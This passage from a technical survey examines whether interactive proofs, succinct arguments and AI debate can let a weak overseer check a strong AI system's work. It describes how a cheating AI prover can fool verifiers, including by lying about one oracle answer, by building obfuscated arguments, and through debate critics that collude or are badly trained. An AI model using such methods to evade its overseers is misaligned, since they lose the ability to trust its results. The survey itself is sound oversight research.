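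The guarantee also holds if the model has unlimited computing power, but it fails if the model can store notes anywhere that the verifier doesn't restore. The verifier must read the whole circuit once in advance. In the running example that would take longer than running the program, so the method saves the verifier time only when the same circuit runs on many inputs. Avoiding cryptography can also make the prover faster. When Guan and colleagues converted Flock, an existing argument system for checking many hashes at once, into this form, its prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast.

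### When the prover is an AI system

An AI system runs on real hardware, so it can't perform 2^128 hash evaluations any more than anyone else can. But computational soundness also depends on the prover not knowing a shortcut, and in 2026 AI systems found several shortcuts in cryptography.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. Guan and colleagues argue against relying on cryptographic assumptions when overseeing AI. They cite an algorithm that builds on the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and solves the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem in subexponential time. Much of today's public-key cryptography relies on this problem being hard.

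In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The results matter here because LWE is a lattice problem. Outside cryptographers assessed them in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The algorithm takes about n^(O(log n)) steps on some lattices with extra algebraic structure, which practical systems use to save space. It would be useless against the current standards, where it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without this structure, and other results in the same collection strengthen the theory behind those lattices. SNARGs for P can use ordinary LWE, which doesn't have the extra structure.

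Less is public about a second set of discoveries. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move to new cryptography immediately. One reason it gave was that AI companies had recently made discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but it did not name the systems (NSA, 2026).

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, don't affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards institute NIST, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

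Neither company has said which systems are weak. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that the problem concerns anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, according to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The companies haven't confirmed this press report.

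*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) mentions an online rumour that Anthropic has already broken RSA, but there is even less support for that claim. Aaronson wrote in late November that he was virtually certain the companies had major results in this area, but much less confident about what they were.

As far as anyone has disclosed, none of these results breaks an assumption that the arguments for P need. Kilian's protocol needs only a hash function, so it would remain secure even if RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were both broken. The joint statement doesn't mention hash functions, but there is indirect evidence that the standard ones are safe. The NIST standards that the companies describe as unaffected include ML-DSA, which hashes each message before signing it, so anyone who could find collisions in its hash function could forge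 signatures.

In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green considered the new attacks well timed, because the world is replacing its public-key cryptography anyway and problems that withstand AI will deserve more trust, unless AI undermines all the hard problems (quoted in Willison, 2026). Even if public-key encryption turned out to be impossible, collision-resistant hash functions might still exist, and Kilian's protocol could be built from them.

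The secrecy is a bigger problem for a verifier than any particular attack. Unreleased models helped to find the weaknesses before people outside the two companies knew about them. If such a model were the prover, it might be able to break an assumption that its verifier still relied on. Cryptographers gain confidence that a problem is hard when many people have publicly tried and failed to solve it, but those failures are weak evidence about what a more capable system could do in private.

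Interactive arguments are safer than encryption against attacks discovered later. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt in the future, but an interactive argument only has to withstand the prover during the conversation. An attack discovered in 2030 doesn't cast doubt on a claim checked in 2026, unless the prover already knew the attack. A verifier can also demand two arguments that depend on different assumptions and accept only if both succeed, so that a cheating prover has to break both assumptions. But this provides little protection against a prover that is better at mathematics than everyone who has examined the assumptions.

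The table compares the ways to check a computation, starting with the proofs that need no assumption. "Near-linear" treats the security parameter as fixed.

| Route | What the verifier assumes | Verifier's work | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly efficient interactive proof | Nothing | Near-linear | Uniform circuits of depth up to about n, or polynomial time with somewhat less than √n bits of memory |
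| Kilian's protocol | The prover can't find hash collisions | Near-linear | All of P |
| Two-message argument | The prover can't break private information retrieval | Near-linear | All of P |
| SNARG | LWE is hard, and someone generated the public parameters honestly | n times a polynomial in λ and log T | All of P |
| Bisection with complete configurations | One of two provers is honest | About n + S · log T | All of P, but near-linear only if S is |
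| Bisection with hash roots | One of two provers is honest, and the other can't find hash collisions | Near-linear | All of P |
| Kol and Raz's protocol | One of two provers is honest | Near-linear | All of P |
| Separate questioning | The two provers can't communicate | Near-linear | All of P |
| Rewinding | The prover keeps no notes outside the snapshot | Near-linear, after reading the whole circuit once | All of P, with a separate reading for each circuit |

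## What a negative answer would mean for overseeing AI systems

AI developers increasingly have to check work that would take too long to redo. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. One hope is that interactive proofs will let a weak overseer, acting as the verifier, cheaply check whatever a strong AI system computes efficiently. This hope combines four premises:

1. The task is a polynomial-time program, and the overseer has its text.
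2. There is one AI system, and the overseer doesn't trust it.
3. Soundness is statistical and holds in the worst case, which means on every input.
4. The overseer's work is near-linear in the length of the input.

A negative answer would mean that at least one task that fits the first premise has no protocol that fits the other three and has an honest prover that runs in polynomial time. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes the question of when oversight protocols are provably impossible, and a negative answer would give one such case. How much this would matter depends on whether overseers need all four premises.

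Letting the honest system take longer than polynomial time might not help, because Goldreich's limit on memory applies to slow provers too.

### Rare tasks and rare inputs

A single problem in P without a doubly efficient interactive proof would make the answer negative, and that problem could be highly artificial. A negative answer therefore would not settle whether typical tasks have such proofs. The existing proofs for computations that have shallow circuits or use little memory would still work.

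The problem that lacks doubly efficient proofs might also take too long to solve to matter in practice. Suppose H_k, the problem of running an arbitrary program for n^k steps, has doubly efficient proofs for every k up to 4 and for no larger k. The answer to the main question would then be no, but on an input the size of the photograph, the affected programs would take more than 2^80 steps, or 38 million years at a billion steps per second.

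Even for an affected task, a candidate protocol may fail on only a vanishing share of inputs. Every candidate must still fail on infinitely many inputs, because if it failed on only finitely many, the verifier could store the answers to those.

High average accuracy doesn't guarantee that the particular answer a user receives is correct. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) therefore train a "self-proving" model to answer a question and then prove its answer to a fixed verification algorithm. They require the model to succeed with high probability on a random input, rather than on every input, but they still require soundness on every input. A poorly trained model is less useful because it will fail to prove some of its correct answers, but it can't prove false ones.

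Amit and colleagues trained a model to compute greatest common divisors and prove the results. For example, a model might output 21 as the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, with the equation 7 · 462 − 3 · 1,071 = 21 as part of the proof. The verifier checks this equation and checks that 21 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of the two numbers must also divide the left side of the equation, which equals 21, so none can be larger than 21.

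Training teaches a model to use a proof system but doesn't create the system. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that self-proving models depend on hand-designed verifiers. If a task has no doubly efficient proof, no training method can produce a model that convinces a sound near-linear verifier of every true claim. A model might still convince such a verifier on nearly all inputs, so a negative answer wouldn't rule out useful self-proving models even for that task.

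An overseer can also give up statistical soundness and use succinct arguments, which are sound only against provers with limited computing power. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, these arguments exist for every polynomial-time computation. If the answer is negative, the overseer would be relying on those assumptions for the computations that have no doubly efficient interactive proof.

### Computer time and human time

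A negative answer to the strict or loose version of the question wouldn't rule out overseers that take n^2 steps. For the photograph, n^2 steps take 18 minutes, which would be acceptable in many settings.

This assumes that the overseer is a computer. A person can read a text of 2^20 bits, about 22,000 words, in an hour and a half. But at one step per second, a person would take 13 years to do n · (log n)^2 steps and 35,000 years to do n^2. In practice, a computer has to do the verifier's calculations, and people only answer the questions that it can't. The overseer therefore has two limits, one on computing time and a much tighter one on human judgements.

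### When the task depends on human judgement

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a contract written by a language model. Lawyers would have to read every passage to say whether the contract is sound. The paper models such a task as a program that can ask an oracle yes-or-no questions. The oracle stands for human judgement or another outside source, such as a search engine.

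The first premise then fails, because the overseer no longer has the full text of the program. The layer-by-layer protocol needs a formula for every gate because it evaluates the gate at random elements of a field. A lawyer can say whether passage 7 or passage 8 is sound, but cannot answer that question for a random field element. Kilian's protocol has a similar problem, since its text must encode how each gate works.

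A result relativizes if it still holds when all parties can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. According to *How to Avoid Debate*, UK AISI's alignment team thinks results on interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

However, no general single-prover protocol can do this efficiently. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved that for every time limit t, some t-step computations with access to a random oracle have no protocol in which the number of questions the verifier asks the oracle is a vanishing fraction of t. This holds even if the verifier can otherwise run for any polynomial number of steps, the protocol is interactive, and soundness is only computational.

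For example, suppose a program makes a million yes-or-no queries to an oracle and reports whether the number of yes answers is odd, while the overseer can make only 10,000 queries. A cheating AI picks one of the million queries at random, pretends that the oracle returned the opposite answer, and otherwise follows the honest strategy. If the oracle had returned that answer, the AI's claim would be true and the overseer would accept it. The overseer can detect the lie only by making that one query, which happens about 1% of the time, so it accepts the false claim about 99% of the time.

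This cheating AI does hardly more work than an honest one, so limiting its computing power doesn't help. In this respect, the impossibility result is more serious for oversight than a negative answer to the main question, which would leave succinct arguments intact. A positive answer wouldn't overcome the impossibility result, because any doubly efficient protocol for all of P would have to use the program's text, which an oracle doesn't have.

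Human judgement isn't random, though. For example, a lawyer usually judges similar passages similarly. Barbara and colleagues point out that succinct arguments exist for some oracles with more structure. A protocol for human judgement therefore has to assume something about either the oracle or the program.

### Programs that tolerate wrong answers

In *How to Avoid Debate*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Liyan Chen, Yael Kalai and Zoe Xi require the program to be ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the program recomputes those questions after each change, and only the direct changes count towards ε.

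The program that checks for an odd number of yes answers isn't robust, because changing one answer reverses its output. A literature review that judges 10,000 studies is robust with ε = 1% if 100 wrong judgements could never change its conclusion.

When no question depends on an earlier answer, the protocol works as follows:

1. The AI runs the program and lists all its questions with their answers.
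2. The parties run an interactive proof of proximity for the claim that the program accepts when it uses this list. The overseer ends up with about 1/ε positions to look up, and the AI reveals those entries.
3. The overseer asks the oracle each of the revealed questions and compares the answers.
4. The AI uses the layer-by-layer protocol to prove that these are the questions the program really asks.

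Suppose the AI's claim is false, so the program rejects when it uses the true list. Because the program is robust, it also rejects when it uses any list that differs from the true one in at most a fraction ε of the entries. The true list is therefore far from every list that would make the program accept, and a proximity proof almost certainly detects this. Steps 3 and 4 prevent the AI from revealing entries of some other list.

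If questions depend on earlier answers, the AI has more ways to cheat. A proximity proof about the later questions only shows that they follow from some list close to the true one. There may be many such lists, and the AI could choose one after seeing which positions the overseer wants. To prevent this, the protocol requires the AI to first send checksums of each level of questions, as in the batching protocols, and the parties run one proximity proof per level.

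The table shows the paper's four main theorems. The program makes ℓ queries in d levels, and its circuit has depth D. The entries leave out logarithmic factors, the length of a query, and the factors for reducing the error and for cryptographic security.

| Program and oracle | Soundness | Overseer's time | Questions to the oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-robust, with one level of questions | Statistical | εℓD + 1/ε + n | 1/ε | D |
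| ε-robust, with d levels | Statistical | d · (εℓD + 1/ε + n) | d/ε | d · D |
| ε-robust, with any number of levels | Computational | 1/ε + n | 1/ε | Constant |
| Any program, if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial | Computational | n | 1 | log n |

For the literature review, the overseer in the third row's protocol judges 2/ε = 200 randomly chosen studies instead of 10,000. If more than 1% of the AI's answers are wrong, the chance that the sample includes none of the wrong ones is at most 14%, and repeating the protocol reduces this chance.

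The overseer's time depends on D only in the two statistically sound protocols. There it includes the term εℓD, which is at least D because the paper assumes that ε is at least 1/ℓ. If the program scrambles data for 2^60 steps between two questions, checking it with either of these protocols takes at least as long as running it. The third protocol avoids this by using Kilian's protocol, which doesn't depend on depth.

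A program that ignores its oracle's answers is as robust as possible, whatever it computes. So if a statistically sound protocol could check every robust polynomial-time program in near-linear time, every problem in P would have a doubly efficient proof. A negative answer to the main question would therefore rule out such a protocol. A positive answer would speed up step 4, but it wouldn't automatically remove D from the proximity proofs in step 2.

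In the protocol in the last row, the overseer asks the oracle only one question. The AI commits to two polynomials, one that gives the i-th question for every i and one that gives the i-th answer. The overseer picks a random field element, learns both polynomials' values there, and asks the oracle whether the second value is the right answer to the first. If the polynomials disagree with the oracle at any point, they disagree with it at almost every point.

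Any database has a low-degree extension, so this protocol could in principle check programs that look things up on the web. But someone the overseer trusts would have to evaluate the extension at a random point, and the obvious way to do that is to read the entire database. The protocol doesn't work for human judgement, because people can't answer questions about random field elements.

### Is human judgement robust?

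Chen, Kalai and Xi consider robustness a natural assumption. People make mistakes, so an output that depends on every answer being right doesn't mean much.

The contract is a difficult case for this view because, if a contract is acceptable only when every passage is sound, one changed answer can reverse the verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

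*How to Avoid Debate* suggests adding redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This isn't enough for the contract. Suppose it has 10,000 passages and 101 lawyers judge each one, giving 1.01 million answers. Changing just 51 answers about one passage can reverse its verdict, so ε must be below about 1/20,000, and the overseer needs at least 20,000 judgements. Asking one lawyer about every passage takes only 10,000. More lawyers wouldn't help, because the total number of answers grows as fast as the number of changes needed.

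Robustness therefore has to come mainly from the task. Conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence meet this requirement better than tasks where one flaw is decisive. The paper lists as open problems how to formalise redundancy and which realistic oversight tasks are robust, and its protocols have not yet been tested in experiments.

### Two competing AI systems

With two competing systems, the program doesn't have to be robust. In the doubly efficient debates of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, system A claims that the program accepts and system B disputes it. Both run in polynomial time if they are honest. In the simplest protocol, A writes out a record of the whole computation, B points to one step that it says is wrong, and the overseer checks only that step. This takes at most one human judgement, whether the contract has a hundred passages or a million. If A changes one answer in the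 program that checks for an odd number, B can point to the changed answer.

The record may be far too long for the overseer to read, so this protocol needs cross-examination, in which the overseer and the debaters can question separate copies of each system that don't know what the other copies have said. If the system is a language model, they can create such a copy by removing the earlier messages from its context. The overseer's work is then proportional to log T times the length of a question, and the protocol works for every polynomial-time program.

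Without cross-examination, the debaters narrow their dispute to one step by bisection, with B choosing which half to dispute each time. The overseer then does about S · log T work, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare with the S^2 of single-prover proofs. With or without cross-examination, the honest system needs only about T · log T steps to win against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

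A negative answer to the main question would have no bearing on these results, because it concerns protocols with a single prover.

Debate requires more human judgements when people disagree. The paper then treats each human answer as random, and A has to state how likely a person is to say yes. Small errors in many of these probabilities can add up to a wrong result, so the program must not be too sensitive to them. The paper measures this sensitivity with a number K, such that if every probability shifts by at most δ, the program's chance of accepting shifts by less than K · δ. The overseer needs about K^2 human judgements, so debate reduces the overseer's work only if K is well below √T.

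If one lawyer judges each of the 10,000 passages, K is about 10,000, because a shift of 0.001% on every passage can change the chance of acceptance by about 10%. Voting does help here, because small shifts in opinion hardly ever change a majority. If 90% of lawyers agree on each passage, asking 101 of them and taking the majority reduces K to about 5. Under the definition of robustness, by contrast, all the changed answers can fall on one passage, where they could change the majority.

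However, the constants in the published protocol are so large that even K = 1 requires about 20 million human judgements of the disputed step. That number doesn't grow with the length of the program, but it is 20 times the number the voting scheme uses for the whole contract.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In these debates, A has to write out the computation in steps that people can judge. But an AI may solve a problem with learned shortcuts that people can't follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers what happens if the human-readable version is too long even for the AI to write. For example, an argument might have a million steps that each take another million steps to explain to a person, for a total of a trillion.

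A could take two million steps instead of a trillion by writing only the short version and explaining only the step that B disputes. But B must know which step to dispute, and a dishonest A can make that step practically impossible to identify.

For example, suppose N is the product of two large secret primes, and A claims that N is prime. A divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of N. B can run a fast test that shows N isn't prime, so B knows that A is wrong about at least one range. But finding that range would bring B much closer to factoring N, and no fast method for factoring such numbers is publicly known. A may not know which range it is either. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Obfuscated arguments have also come up in experiments, according to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving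 and colleagues, 2025).

The checkpoint protocols face a similar difficulty, but their solution works only for programs whose steps have known formulas.

One idea for debate is to have B test whether A can answer such questions by multiplying two primes of B's choosing and asking a fresh copy of A about the ranges of possible factors. B knows the right answers, so it can expose a lie. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also gives a case where this fails. Some puzzles ask for an input whose hash has a prescribed value, and B can't create a solved example because finding any solution is hard. If B may choose the hash value, it can pick an input first and compute its hash.

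In prover-estimator debate, B gives a probability for each of A's subclaims instead of having to find the flaw. A then has to choose one subclaim and say whether B's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the example, at most two ranges contain a factor, so B can give each of A's 1,000 subclaims a probability of 99.8%. If the subclaims were independent, the probability that all of them are true would be only about 14%. To win, A would have to show that one of B's probabilities is wrong, which it can't do without knowing more about the factors.

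Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest B can win on average with about as much effort as A. But a correct argument can lose if small doubts about its subclaims add up. An honest A therefore needs a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. If no such argument exists, the protocol rejects a true claim but still doesn't accept false ones. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

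Robustness, the bound on K and stability are different conditions, but each limits how much small errors can affect a conclusion. This suggests that arguments that a small error can overturn are hard to oversee with either one AI system or two.

### Are the assumptions of debate realistic?

Debate requires the AI systems to have equal abilities and the right incentives, and at least one of them to be truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi doubt these assumptions and find the last one especially worrying. They note that the original 2018 proposal for debate depended on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not be true in every setting.

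Supporters can reply that, for some computations, the honest side provably wins even against a much more capable opponent if A has to write out every step in a form that people can judge. Equal ability matters more when the argument leaves out steps, but even then prover-estimator debate needs only comparable effort from the two sides if the argument is stable.

Supporters of debate also want to train systems to be truthful, rather than assume they are, by rewarding each system for winning. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists what a developer would have to show. Training must have come close to an equilibrium, where neither system gains much by changing its strategy. The system must rarely make mistakes at that equilibrium, its error rate must not rise during use, and the remaining errors must not be able to cause unacceptable harm. The paper's summary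 adds that the case also depends on good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments.

Complexity theory can't show that a training run has reached such an equilibrium, so the objection about incentives still stands. A badly trained single prover fails to convince the overseer of a correct answer, but a debate critic that is badly trained or colludes with its opponent may lead the overseer to accept a false one. An overseer who relies on debate therefore needs more evidence about how the systems behave.

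### Tasks that nobody can write as a program

Even if every problem in P had a doubly efficient proof, the overseer would still need a program that defines the right answer, and nobody has one for tasks like writing a fair contract or proposing a safe experiment. An AI system is itself a program, so it could prove that its neural network produced a certain answer, but this wouldn't show that the answer is good.

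Debate covers some of these tasks. A can propose a plan, justify it step by step, and defend the justification against B. People don't need to know how to find the plan, but they must be able to judge each step of the justification. *How to Avoid Debate* proves results only for programs that the overseer could run given enough time and answers from the oracle. It leaves open whether any protocol can work when the overseer doesn't have a description of the computation.

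The human answers can also be wrong. Irving explains that theoretical models of debate assume a laborious checking procedure that consults people and would give a safe answer if run in full. A protocol only reduces the work this procedure takes. If most lawyers misunderstand a clause, the full procedure gives the wrong verdict, and an efficient protocol will confirm it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that the classical theory assumes a verifier that makes every check exactly, while human reviewers make mistakes. A computer can take over the arithmetic, but errors in human judgement remain whatever the answer to the main question.
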